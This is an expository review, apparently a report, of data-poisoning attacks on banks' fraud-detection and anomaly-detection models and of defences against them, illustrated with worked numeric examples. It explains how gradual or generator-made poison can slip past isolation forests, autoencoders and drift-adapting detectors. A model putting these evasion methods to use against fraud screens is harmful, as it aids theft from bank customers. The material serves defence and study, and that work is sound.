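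Another approach is to ask a language model. Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, gave two models samples of 20 rows and asked whether each sample was real or synthetic. On census data with readable labels such as job titles, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified every CTGAN and TVAE sample in the main comparison, while Llama 3.1 8B labeled them all real. On a second census dataset, which used numeric codes, Llama labeled every sample synthetic.

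Gemini classified every sample from the second dataset correctly when it was given only the rows. When Slokom and colleagues also gave it statistics about the full dataset, it did worse, calling every CTGAN sample real. Both models reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong. Each result rests on only 8 to 12 samples, and both models are now well behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do. They are still a good reason for a bank to test any such model on known real and synthetic samples of its own data before relying on its answers.

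### Poison made by a generator

The generators described so far are trained only to imitate real data. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) added a third network, a classifier that stands in for the model under attack. They trained the generator both to make records that the discriminator classifies as real and to increase the classifier's error when it trains on them. A weight sets the balance between these two goals, which is again the trade-off between harm and visibility.

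They tested this on images of handwritten 3s and 5s. Before training, they screened the images with the same method that had worked well against the "optimal" poison in the Spambase emails, set to reject either 5% or 10% of genuine images. At both settings, whenever the generator's objective gave any weight to avoiding detection, the screen rejected a smaller share of poisoned images than of genuine ones.

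Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator avoids regions where genuine images are sparse. Genuine data include some odd cases, and the screen removes those first. If such a screen removes 5% of 100,000 genuine records and 3% of 1,000 poisoned ones, the poisoned share rises from 0.99% to 1.01%, which makes the training data slightly worse.

The damage was moderate unless the attacker controlled a lot of the data. The classifier's error rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when poisoned records made up 40% of the training set. A targeted attack needed much less poisoned data. In a test with all ten digits, poisoning 4% of the data raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall error increased only slightly.

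These results come from images. The attacker knew the model and its training data and could set every field and label, unlike a thief who pays through Giulia's account. The screen also used distances between images, so the experiment doesn't show how an isolation forest or an autoencoder would do. But the screen failed because the poison stayed where genuine data are dense, which would cause problems for those detectors too.

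In *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019) consider an employee who wants to hide fraud from auditors by adding false entries to a company's books. They generate entries with an adversarial autoencoder, an autoencoder with a discriminator that pushes the middle layer's values towards a chosen distribution. Decoding a new point from that distribution produces a new entry. They trained the model on 307,457 real accounting entries from one company and on a set of simulated mobile payments.

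The paper gives two examples of what generated entries could do. In one, several generated entries replace a single payment that would have exceeded a limit on amounts. In the other, generated entries surround a payment from a seldom-used account so that the payment is no longer isolated. This resembles the masking that weakens isolation forests.

Schreyer and colleagues judged the entries regular partly because their own network's discriminator rated them as likely. That rating shows that the entries fit what the network had learned, but the researchers didn't run an audit tool or an anomaly detector on the results, so it's unclear whether the entries would pass an independent check. In the first example, the replacement amounts add up to the original payment to the cent, so a check that examines related entries together, like BankSealer's limits on daily totals, could still detect them.

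### Filtering artificial frauds before training

A bank that makes its own artificial frauds already knows which records are synthetic and what their labels should be, but some may be poor examples of fraud. Systems that add GAN-made frauds to the training data, such as the one *BE-RAGAN* (Tang, 2026) describes, depend on the quality of those records.

*SMOTE-AAE-RF* (Rawat, Thada and Mishra, 2026) uses an adversarial autoencoder to filter artificial frauds generated by SMOTE, a method older than GANs. SMOTE picks a known fraud and one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds, then creates a record at a random point between them. From frauds of €400 and €600, it might create one of €460. This is simple and fast, but the new record may fall among legitimate payments or nearly duplicate an existing fraud.

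The filter gives each artificial fraud, x, a score based on its middle-layer values, z:

score = a × reconstruction error − b × ln p(z) − c × ln D(z) + d × density(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of z under the chosen distribution, D(z) is the discriminator's output, density(z) measures how crowded the middle layer is around z, and a to d are weights. The first three terms raise the score of records that don't fit what the network has learned. The last raises the score of records that have many near neighbours and so add little new information. The filter removes any record whose score exceeds a threshold. Because the autoencoder is used for quality control, a mistaken removal discards an artificial example instead of a real payment.

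Rawat and colleagues compared a random forest trained with and without the filter. The filter made no difference on the public set of 284,807 card payments, where recall was 100% either way. With the filter, recall rose from 94.9% to 95.6% on vehicle insurance claims and from 95.2% to 99.0% on toll payments. Some of the other results are inconsistent. On credit-card defaults, the reported F1 score with the filter is 0.896, higher than both precision (0.882) and recall (0.893), although an F1 score always lies between them.

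A larger problem is that the study created the artificial frauds before splitting the data into training and test sets. The card data contain about 492 real frauds and 284,315 legitimate payments. Balancing the two groups requires about 283,800 artificial frauds, so more than 99.8% of the frauds in the test set were artificial. Many would have been close to frauds in the training set, because SMOTE had made them from the same few hundred originals. The perfect recall therefore shows mainly that the model could detect other SMOTE records. Without artificial frauds in the data, the random forest's recall was 77%. A fair test would make artificial frauds only from the training set and measure recall on real frauds held out from training.

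The filter may also discard the examples a bank needs most. Rawat and colleagues want to remove artificial frauds that overlap with legitimate payments, because they make the two groups harder to separate. The Milan defence did almost the opposite, keeping only the artificial frauds that the current model misclassified as legitimate. An overlapping record may be the right example for catching thieves who imitate their victims. Whether to keep it depends on whether a thief could make such a payment, and the autoencoder has no information about that.

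### Synthetic and poisoned are separate questions

Suppose a bank's archive contains 1,500 artificial frauds that the bank made and labelled correctly, 100 poisoned records from real payments through stolen accounts, and 20 poisoned synthetic records from a purchased dataset. A perfect detector of synthetic records would flag 1,520 records, but only 20 of them would be poisoned, so its precision for finding poisoned records would be 1.3%. It would miss the 100 poisoned records from real payments, so its recall would be 17%.

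The bank can avoid most of those false alarms by marking its own artificial records when it makes them and testing only the rest. If a supplier sold a file as genuine payments, finding a generated row in it is a good reason to question the whole file, though the supplier may have an innocent reason for including it, such as protecting customers' privacy. A file that passes the test may still be poisoned.

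## Can the screen trust the data it learns from?

An unsupervised screen learns what normal payments look like from the same archive it is supposed to check. If that archive already contains poisoned records, the screen learns to treat them as normal and gives later records like them lower anomaly scores.

Developers of many detectors avoid this problem by assuming a clean training set. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), for example, describes an autoencoder for industrial systems trained only on 1,130,950 observations labelled normal. That is reasonable if the labels are reliable, but banks often label a transaction "legitimate" only because the fraud model raised no alert.

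Contamination can be accidental or deliberate. Accidental contamination includes undetected frauds, mistyped amounts and duplicated rows. Nobody chose these records with the detector in mind, so they are usually scattered, and isolation forests tolerate scattered anomalies fairly well. Deliberate contamination can be gradual. An attacker adds records that are only slightly unusual, waits for the detector to learn from them, and then adds slightly more unusual ones. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this risk in *Antidote* (2009), in a detector of network attacks based on principal component analysis.

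### How each detector absorbs poison

In an isolation forest, extra records fill the empty space around an anomaly, so isolating it takes more random splits. Suppose the archive again holds payments of €10, €12, €14, €16 and €18, and the bank flags any score above 0.75. A €100 payment scores 0.77, so the bank catches it. But if a €40 payment comes first, it scores 0.73 and enters the archive. A €60 payment then scores 0.69 and enters too, followed by an €80 payment that scores 0.67. After these three, the €100 payment scores 0.66 and the bank no longer flags it.

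The effect again depends on the poison's share of the data. In the Milan experiment that share was 0.02%, so about 95% of samples of 256 records would contain no poison, and a forest built on the whole archive would hardly change. A forest built for a single customer is much easier to shift. Giulia makes about 100 transfers a year, so adding ten false ones would make them 9% of her records, roughly the share at which masking begins.

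An autoencoder learns to rebuild poisoned records because training reduces the average error across all records, including the poisoned ones. At first, ordinary records cause nearly all of that error, but their share falls as the network learns to rebuild them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records are poisoned and each still has an error of 1, while the error on the rest has fallen to 0.00007, as it did for genuine payments in the Fraud Detection Handbook's example. The poisoned records then account for about 93% of the total error, so almost any further improvement has to come from rebuilding them better.

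Whether the network can learn to reconstruct the poisoned records depends partly on the size of its middle layer and partly on whether the records resemble one another. If all 100 follow one pattern, the network has to learn only one new relation between the fields, whereas 100 unrelated records would require many. Autoencoders are therefore most likely to learn poisoned records that share a pattern.

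### A detector that follows the average

Nobody seems to have proved how fast gradual poisoning can shift an isolation forest or an autoencoder. There is a proof for a simpler detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed for use against network attacks. It keeps a window of n records, calculates their average, c, and accepts a new record, x, only if it lies within a distance r of c. When it accepts x, it removes an older record, xᵢ, and the average becomes

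c′ = c + (x − xᵢ)/n

If the removed record xᵢ equals the average c, one accepted record x can move the average by at most r/n, since x can be at most r away from c.

If Giulia's window holds 100 transfers averaging €90, and the bank accepts anything within €120 of the average, her upper limit is €210. A false payment of €210 raises the average by €1.20, so the next one can be €211.20. After i false payments, each at the current limit, the average has moved by i/n times r, where n is the number of transfers in the window and r is the €120 tolerance. Kloft and Laskov proved that the average moves at the same expected speed if the detector removes a random record each time.

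The alternative is to keep every record, so that each new one counts for less. The average can then move by at most ln(1 + i/n) times r. The table shows how many false records it takes to move the average if the screen starts with 100 genuine records and receives no more genuine ones.

| Shift in the average | Fixed window of 100 | All records kept |
|---|---|---|
| €120 (one r) | 100 | at least 172 |
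| €240 (two r) | 200 | at least 639 |
| €360 (three r) | 300 | at least 1,909 |

If the detector keeps all past records, an attacker must inject a very large number of poisoned ones to cause a large shift, but the detector also stops adapting when customers' habits change. A larger fixed window is a compromise, since doubling its size n halves the speed of the drift.

In practice, Giulia keeps making payments too, and these pull the average back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new records, each new record pushes the average forward by νr/n on average. Once the average has moved a distance d, the genuine records pull it back by (1 − ν)d/n. The two balance when

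d = r × ν/(1 − ν)

so the expected shift never exceeds this distance, however long the attack lasts. If a thief makes one payment a month and Giulia makes eight, ν is 1/9 and the average shifts by at most €15. To get a €450 payment accepted, the thief would have to shift it by €240, which would take two-thirds of all the payments on the account.

This bound assumes that Giulia's habits stay the same and that the detector keeps accepting her payments. If the average moves so far that the detector starts rejecting them, they no longer pull it back. To guard against this, Kloft and Laskov monitor the rate of false alarms. If it passes a set level, the system returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while. With that level at 0.5%, the bound in the example rises only from €15 to about €15.70. They suggest caching new data, for instance for 24 hours, so that there is enough to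 estimate the rate before the detector learns from it.

A test of the theory on real web traffic used 20 kinds of attack. To hide an attack, the attacker had to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

These figures are reassuring for limits that apply to all customers, because an attacker would need 55,000 false payments to make up 5.5% of a million transfers. An individual profile is less protected because a few payments can make up 5.5% of its data. The individual profiles that did better in the BankSealer tests are therefore also easier to poison.

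The bound depends on a limit on distance, which an autoencoder's score doesn't always provide. The network can rebuild some very distant records perfectly, and a single such record could move an average a long way, so a bank would also need a rule on size.

Drift that has been slowed can still go undetected. In tests on simulated robots, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that detectors absorbed drift below a certain strength without ever raising an alarm. With somewhat stronger drift, one robot fell within about 30 steps, before the detector had the 50 or so steps of data it needed. A bank that waits for a long series of odd payments may have a similar problem, because money leaves with each payment.

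### Evidence from a water plant

The most direct tests of gradual poisoning against autoencoders come from industrial control. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used data from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. Their autoencoder learned how readings such as water level and flow are related, and they retrained it only on readings that had raised no alert. The attacker controlled a sensor, knew everything about the detector, and tried to shift what it classified as normal until it no longer flagged a false reading that could, for example, make a tank overflow.

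The autoencoder resisted all ten relevant attacks in the dataset at their original size. When Kravchik and Shabtai made the attacks smaller, four of the ten succeeded, including one small enough to need no poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other. On an artificial signal, the largest shift they achieved in one test took more poisoned samples than the original training data contained.

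They concluded that data with a "strong internal structure" are hard to poison. Later the same year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported much less reassuring results in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated seven of the same ten attacks by altering normal readings, because the recordings didn't show the true water levels during the attacks. Their simpler method succeeded for six of the seven, even when the autoencoder examined the longest sequences they tried, using between 5 and 39 poisoned stretches of readings. On artificial signals and with unlimited time, they could make the detector accept almost any target, though they considered such long attacks impractical.

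The different set-ups probably explain much of the disagreement. In the first study, most of the false readings were far outside the sensor's normal range, so it was hard for a detector to learn to treat them as normal. The later simulations produced changes no larger than the width of that range. Thieves who imitate their victims keep their transactions within the victims' normal range, so the later result seems more relevant to payments.

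Both studies found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and the later one found that longer sequences did too. These defences work well in a plant because physics ties the readings together. If water flows into a tank and none flows out, the level has to rise. Some of the bank's data is tied together as strictly, such as a payment and the balance after it, but nothing forces Giulia to send €90 instead of €180. On the plant's data, Kravchik and colleagues could cut the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. A bank that did the same would probably flag many customers who had just changed their habits. Long sequences are also hard to get from customers who make few transfers.

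Payments give a detector less structure to rely on than the plant's sensor readings do, but they also give an attacker less control. The plant's attacker controlled every reading from a sensor, whereas Giulia's thief shares the account with Giulia, whose own payments pull the detector back toward her usual spending.

### Cleaning the data during training

In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) try to remove contamination before training the final detector. They train an autoencoder for only ten passes through the data, while its output is still unstable. After each pass, they measure the cosine similarity between every record and its rebuilt version, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. They then take the standard deviation of the changes in each record's similarity from one pass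 to the next.

Suppose one record's similarity goes from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. The changes are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Another record's similarity goes from 0.50 to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.30, and its changes have a standard deviation of 0.33. An isolation forest examines these standard deviations and removes the records that stand out.

Unlike many cleaning methods, this one doesn't require an estimate of how much of the data is contaminated. Across several detectors and ten datasets, it improved the F1 score by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the good records, though that could still mean losing up to 10,000 from an archive of 100,000. It performed poorly when contamination exceeded about 23%, and it removed some records even from clean data.

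The results on card fraud are weaker. Cleaning did not change the autoencoder's F1 score. For the isolation forest, one of the paper's tables shows the score falling by 0.07 and another shows it rising from 0.28 to 0.67, so it's hard to know whether cleaning helped.

The method assumes that bad records are sparse and that the network reconstructs them unstably in the early training passes. This may be true of missed frauds and recording errors, but it is less likely to be true of a careful thief's transfer, which resembles many genuine ones and should become easier to reconstruct at about the same rate as they do. Masakuna and colleagues contaminated their data with known anomalies, such as network attacks and ordinary card frauds, not with records designed to get past the cleaning.

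*Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) describes a method that excludes whole contributors instead of single records. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them. In this method, the server also measures how far each participant's model is from the shared one. After a warm-up period, it sorts the participants into two groups by this distance and leaves out the more distant group.

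The experiment simulated 100 participants monitoring network traffic. The detector was Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to place ordinary records close to a central point and rates records as more abnormal the farther they are from it. Anomalies made up 10% of the training data overall and half of the data held by each affected participant. The table shows the F1 scores on three public datasets.

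| Training | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data together, clean | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| All data together, contaminated | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Federated, everyone included | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Federated, distant group left out | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |

Contamination did little harm on two datasets but a lot on IDS2018, where leaving out the distant group undid most of the harm. Federated training alone helped much less, and on NF-UQ-NIDS it did worse than central training on contaminated data. Kamiguchi and Nishio used the test labels to choose the best point in each training run, and all the scores come from those points. A bank without such labels couldn't choose them, though Kamiguchi and Nishio's method also had the most stable scores during training.

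This method could suit banks that train a shared detector, because it might exclude a member whose data is badly contaminated. It assumes that most participants are clean and that contamination visibly changes the models of the rest, but it doesn't require each bad record to be hard to reconstruct. A few dozen false payments spread over several banks would hardly change any of their models. The method could also exclude an honest bank whose customers are unusual, such as one that mainly serves exporters. Kamiguchi and Nishio leave differences in participants' normal data to future work.

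### Trusted sets and how they age

A detector can learn what is normal from a trusted set of records that someone has checked, rather than from the data it screens. Paudice and colleagues' detectors worked this way. The trusted set doesn't have to be very large, and if poison is rare, the set may contain none even before anyone checks it. For example, if 0.02% of an archive is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 records has an 82% chance of containing no poison.

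Making the training set cover everything that customers legitimately do is harder. If one genuine payment in 1,000 follows some rare pattern, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. A detector trained on that sample might then flag all 100 such payments in an archive of 100,000. The bank would need about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of including at least one example. Checking that many would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

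Proving that a larger archive is clean takes more work. To be 95% confident that less than 0.02% of it is poisoned, the bank would have to check about 15,000 random records and find no poison. That calculation assumes that the checkers can recognise poison. An investigator who looks only at the amount, time and location of a careful thief's transfer has the same information as the detector, and may well approve it.

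The bank can instead ask the customer to confirm the payment, or wait for complaints and reports about the recipient. But if it waits three months before trusting a payment, its newest trusted record is always three months old, and BankSealer's published settings would already have cut that record's weight to less than a third of its original value.

How long a trusted set stays useful depends on how quickly customers change their behavior. The detectors that Thimonier and colleagues trained on French card payments from 2018 had lost much of their already modest accuracy by 2020, although the pandemic probably made the drop unusually large. Updating the trusted set regularly solves this problem but gives attackers another opportunity to poison the data gradually.

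Honest changes can look exactly like that kind of poisoning. If Giulia's transfers rise from €90 to €95, then €100 and €105, the amounts alone can't show whether she has moved to a more expensive area or a thief is testing what the bank will accept. If the change is sudden, such as a new job that leads her to make regular transfers of €250, every transfer exceeds her limit of €210. After enough of these alarms, Kloft and Laskov's safeguard would go back to the earlier state, which would flag the same payments again. Someone at the bank would have to decide that her habits had changed.

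Keeping old trusted sets can at least make slow drift easier to see. If Giulia's limit rises by 5% a month, each monthly comparison shows only a small change, but after a year the limit has gone from €210 to about €377. Comparing today's detector with last year's would show the whole increase. The bank could then check who received the larger payments. The change is much more likely to be honest if they went to a landlord she has paid for years than if they went to an account opened last month.

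## What false alarms cost, and which other checks help

Even a weak screen may be worth running if its drawbacks are small. An isolation forest can score a few hundred thousand records in seconds, so it needs very little computing time. The main drawback is that the screen also flags good records, and how much harm this does depends on what the bank does with them.

Suppose an archive of 500,000 records contains 100 poisoned ones, and a screen flags the 1% with the highest scores and catches half of the poisoned ones. It flags 5,000 records, of which 50 are poisoned, so 99% of the flags are wrong. The screen is still far better than chance, since 5,000 records picked at random would contain only one poisoned record on average. Most flags are wrong because good records outnumber poisoned ones by about 5,000 to 1. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only 50 of the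 499,900 good records, or 0.01%.

Catching half the poison is also optimistic if a thief imitates customers well, because the screen may then do no better than chance.

### Deleting, down-weighting or reviewing

The bank can delete the flagged records, give them less weight in training, or ask staff to review them. The table compares these options for the example, with down-weighted records given a fifth of the normal weight. Reviewers are assumed to spend five minutes on each record, recognise half the poisoned records they see and reject no good ones.

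| Treatment | Poison left, in full records | Good data lost, in full records | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100 | 0 | none |
| Delete | 50 | 4,950 | none |
| Down-weight to 0.2 | 60 | 3,960 | none |
| Review | 75 | 0 | 417 hours |

Removing half of the false records may not remove half of the harm. In the earlier decision-tree example, 40 false records cut the suspicion score for one kind of payment from 0.75 to 0.375. If the bank deletes 20 of the 40, the score rises to 30/60 = 0.5, exactly at the cut-off. If it down-weights them instead, the score rises only to 30/64 = 0.47, so the bank still accepts the next such payment. A thief who expects to lose half the records can also try to make more.

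Reviewers spend about 17 hours for each poisoned record they find. The bank can spread this work out by saving past decisions. If the archive covers a year and the bank retrains every two weeks, only about 19,000 records are new each time, and reviewing the top 1% of those takes 16 hours. But as with building a trusted set, reviewers need information that the detector lacked, such as the customer's answer to a phone call.

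### What deletion destroys

A detector flags the rarest records, so the 4,950 lost out of 500,000 may include the fraud model's only examples of some honest behaviour. Losing a random 1% of records would be harmless.

Suppose the archive contains 480 large first payments to foreign accounts, of which 80 are known frauds and 400 are legitimate, such as university fees or deposits on holiday homes. A model that groups them together gives the next such payment a suspicion score of 80/480 = 0.17 and accepts it. If the screen flags 350 of the legitimate payments and the bank deletes them but keeps all the known frauds, the score rises to 80/130 = 0.62, and the model blocks the next parent's payment to a foreign university. Down-weighting the flagged payments instead of deleting them does less damage, with a score of 80/200 = 0.40.

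Deleting flagged frauds as well leaves the model with fewer examples of how frauds differ from honest payments. If the screen flags 70 of the 80 frauds, the score stays at 10/60 = 0.17, but only ten frauds remain for training. This is a real danger because isolation forests and autoencoders are often good at finding ordinary frauds, and the better they are at it, the more useful examples they remove.

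Detectors can also flag legitimate new habits. If customers start using a new kind of instant payment, the first few hundred records look rare. If the bank deletes them and trains the next detector on the cleaned archive, these payments still look rare a month later, and the bank may delete the new records too.

False alarms can fall more heavily on a small group of customers without changing the overall flag rate. Suppose 10,000 of the 500,000 records come from recent immigrants who send money home. If the screen flags 10.8% of their records and 0.8% of everyone else's, it still flags 1% overall. The fraud model then learns less about those customers and may block more of their payments. In Marinacci's test at an Italian bank, the isolation forest flagged disproportionately many private individuals whom investigators had already cleared, which is some evidence that detectors burden honest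 people unevenly. The test didn't show which groups those individuals belonged to. A bank can look for such differences by comparing flag rates across age groups, regions and lengths of customer history.

Deleting records can also affect a bank's dealings with its regulators. *In data we trust* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US banking regulator requires banks, depending on the model, to document which data they exclude and why. The European Banking Authority recommends controls during data preparation to detect and prevent bias. A high anomaly score alone would be a weak explanation for deleting a tenth of one group's records.

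### When a weak screen pays for itself

Deleting flagged records costs a bank money at every retraining, but helps only if someone is attacking. Lunghi and colleagues similarly say that defences against evasion can cause an unjustifiable loss of accuracy when there is no threat. Suppose deletion costs a bank €20,000 a year in missed frauds and wrongly blocked payments, and would save it €100,000 in a year with a poisoning attack. Deletion then pays for itself only if such attacks happen more than once every five years on average. No bank can estimate this rate with much confidence, because there appear to be no publicly confirmed cases.

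Reviewing flagged records is easier to justify because some will be frauds that the bank mislabeled as legitimate, and others will contain ordinary mistakes. Correcting them improves the next model even if nobody tried to poison the data.

The Moroccan central bank collects companies' annual financial statements, which may contain errors, and checking every figure by hand takes too long. It had been choosing which entries staff should check by using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record lies from the average while allowing for how the fields vary together. Ahl Mbarek (2024), in *Outlier detection optimization using machine learning for improving data quality*, built a tool for the bank's analysts that combines an isolation forest, an autoencoder and a GAN-based detector.

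This approach works well for honest errors. A company might report its revenue in dirhams on a form that expects thousands of dirhams, making the figure a thousand times too large. Nobody tried to make that figure look ordinary, and an analyst can usually resolve the flag by checking last year's statement or asking the company. A flag on a careful thief's transfer is much harder to resolve.

In the reported tests, the isolation forest found all 10 outliers among 100 records, and the GAN-based detector found all 10 among 1,000, both without a false alarm. But the data were artificial, with normal values that Ahl Mbarek drew from a bell curve and outliers from a wider range, so the tests mainly show that the detectors can find values far from the rest. The combined tool also learned from labelled outliers, and a bank has no such labels for poisoned records.

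### What official bodies advise

The most direct official advice on anomaly detection is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It advises developers to run anomaly detection before training to "identify and remove malicious or suspicious data points", and to clean the data again before every retraining.

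That advice includes no warning that poisoned records can look ordinary. The agencies come closest when they discuss datasets collected from the web, where they say subtle edits that seem valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. They also want training data to be representative, which is hard to reconcile with deleting whatever is unusual.

Their advice on telling attacks from natural drift is riskier for a bank. They say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks. This may be right on average, but a thief can poison a model gradually so that the bank mistakes the attack for drift.

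The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) is more cautious. It notes that cleaning works less well against stealthy poison, and that two cleaning methods developed for images failed against correctly labelled poison in malware detectors. Against targeted poisoning, it suggests combining cleaning with access controls and records of where data came from. It also cites a proof that defences can't always stop poison aimed at one subgroup of the data, which is probably the kind of attack a thief would want.

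Financial supervisors have said much less about anomaly detection. Crisanto and colleagues found that most deal with AI data security through their existing rules on data, models and cyber risk. In its draft guidelines, Singapore did ask for regular checks of data for anomalies, drift and possible bias, but it did not treat them as a complete defence against poisoning. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, Singapore issued the final version in October 2026, and the requirements on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect in October 2028.

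Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* reports that Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published guidance on AI and technology risk in December 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a commentary on Mondaq says supervisors will probably treat it as a benchmark. QA Financial's *Europe’s AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* says that BaFin called for tests that simulate attacks, including data poisoning. This may be the most useful official suggestion for a bank that screens its data, because the bank can learn what share of poisoned records its screen catches only by planting harmless test records in a copy of the archive and counting how many the screen finds.

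Two broader statements focus on knowing what data a firm holds. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) bases prevention on up-to-date inventories of technology, including data repositories. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 sound practices covering data governance and cyber risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

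### Records of where data came from

A detector that ignores labels can't detect when an employee relabels known frauds, but a cryptographic hash can reveal the change. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering even one label produces a different code. The bank stores the codes where the people who edit the data can't change them. Before each retraining, it computes the codes again and compares them with the stored ones.

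The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version, and that the bank keep a log that people can add to but not delete from. If the database fails its check, they advise stopping the training run and auditing the data. An employee with permission to change labels could still sign a false change, but the bank could trace it to that employee.

This covers tampering with stored data and with a purchased dataset after its supplier has signed it. It doesn't help against Giulia's thief, because the log would correctly show that the transfer came from her account. It also doesn't help if the supplier's data was poisoned before it was signed.

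Hashing is reliable and takes little computing power, but tracing every record through a bank's old systems is much harder. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published principles for managing risk data and expected the largest banks to comply by 2016. As Crisanto and colleagues recount, the committee's 2023 review found that only two of 31 banks fully complied with all the principles, and incomplete records of where data came from were one obstacle. The principles cover far more than fraud data, so a bank could probably protect a single training database sooner.

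A log of who supplied or changed each training record also helps after an attack. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a model's suspicious mistake back to the training records responsible. With the log, the bank can then check everything else from the same source.

### Waiting for complaints

A bank can give victims time to complain before it uses new payments as training examples of legitimate ones. Suppose the bank has accepted 100 fraudulent payments, and victims report 60 of them within 30 days and 90 within 90 days. If the bank trains after 30 days, 40 of the payments are still wrongly labelled legitimate, compared with 10 if it waits 90 days. The 90 reported by then also become correctly labelled examples of fraud.

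Waiting for customer complaints before retraining works no matter how ordinary a payment looks. The Milan experiment gives indirect support, since far fewer false records entered the training data when the model caught thefts before the next retraining. But the simulated customers never complained, so the experiment didn't measure the benefit of waiting. Waiting fails if the victim doesn't notice a small theft, or if the account holder is working with the thief.

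This delay means the model learns about new habits three months late. If a bank tried to shorten it by using confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only the apparently legitimate payments, its newest data would contain only frauds. For a payment service that customers started using last month, the model would see only the fraudulent uses and might block the legitimate ones. The bank could avoid this by holding both kinds back for the same time, or by correcting for the missing legitimate payments.

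### Limiting one customer's influence

A bank can cap how many records each account contributes to the training data. If a thief controls five accounts and makes 20 payments from each, a cap of five records per account cuts the thief's 100 records to 25, even if none of them looks odd. But the cap also cuts a small firm's 200 honest payments to five, so the model learns less about busy customers. The cap doesn't affect a thief who makes one payment from each of 100 accounts, though this requires many more stolen accounts.

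Differential privacy formalizes this limit. It adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more protection. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. For k records the limit becomes e^(kε). With 100 records that is about 22,000, so the guarantee barely limits their combined effect. NIST also notes that the method can make models less accurate.

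A bank can also divide its data into separate groups, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned record can then affect only one model. Suppose the bank divides its customers into 101 groups, and the models vote 70 to 31 to block a payment. A thief with five accounts can change at most five votes, so the bank still blocks the payment by at least 65 to 36. This guarantee holds for any records the thief makes, as long as each model uses only its own group's data.

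This method is limited by how rare frauds are. If the 500,000 records include 500 known frauds, each of the 101 models gets about five, far too few to learn from. Using ten groups would give each model about 50 frauds, but then five stolen accounts could influence half the votes. The method therefore suits a very large bank, or several banks training together, better than a small one.

### Training with and without a batch

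The bank can test how records affect the model instead of whether they look unusual. An early method, RONI, came from research on spam filters. It trains the model with and without a record and rejects the record if adding it reduces accuracy. The test can therefore catch harmful records that look ordinary.

If each test requires one minute of training, testing 500,000 records one at a time takes 347 days. Testing them in 500 batches of 1,000 takes a little over eight hours. NIST says later methods have also reduced the computation needed.

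Because targeted poison barely changes overall accuracy, the bank should compare scores for particular kinds of payment. In the decision-tree example, a batch containing all 40 false records would cut one group's score from 0.75 to 0.375, an easy drop to spot. If the thief's records were spread over 40 batches, one per batch, each batch would cut the score only to 30/41 = 0.73. The thief's records are more likely to end up in the same batch if the bank groups records by supplier, recipient or connection instead of by date.

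A legitimate change in customer behavior can shift scores as much as poisoned records do. The comparison identifies which batch affects the scores, but someone still has to find out whether its records are false. The bank also needs a trusted set of test records with reliable labels.

### Links between accounts

A bank can group payments by recipient to find thefts that no single transfer shows, because even a careful thief has to send the money somewhere. Suppose a thief makes 100 ordinary-looking transfers from 30 stolen accounts to four recipient accounts. Each recipient then gets money from seven or eight people who have no other connection with one another.

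Checking accounts can take much less work than checking transfers. If the archive also contains 10,000 honest new recipients and 1% of them are paid by as many strangers, the bank has 104 accounts to investigate. At half an hour each, that takes 52 hours and could expose all 100 poisoned records. Reviewing the screen's 5,000 flagged transfers took 417 hours and found 25 of them.

These numbers are illustrative, and the argument for this check comes from how thieves collect money, not from a poisoning experiment. New plumbers, landlords and charities also receive money from strangers, so the bank would have to investigate before blocking anyone. A thief could avoid the check by using a different recipient for each victim, which would take 30 accounts instead of four. Thieves can also use recipients at several banks, so each bank sees only part of the pattern. Sharing the data would help, but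 data-protection law restricts the sharing of customers' personal information.
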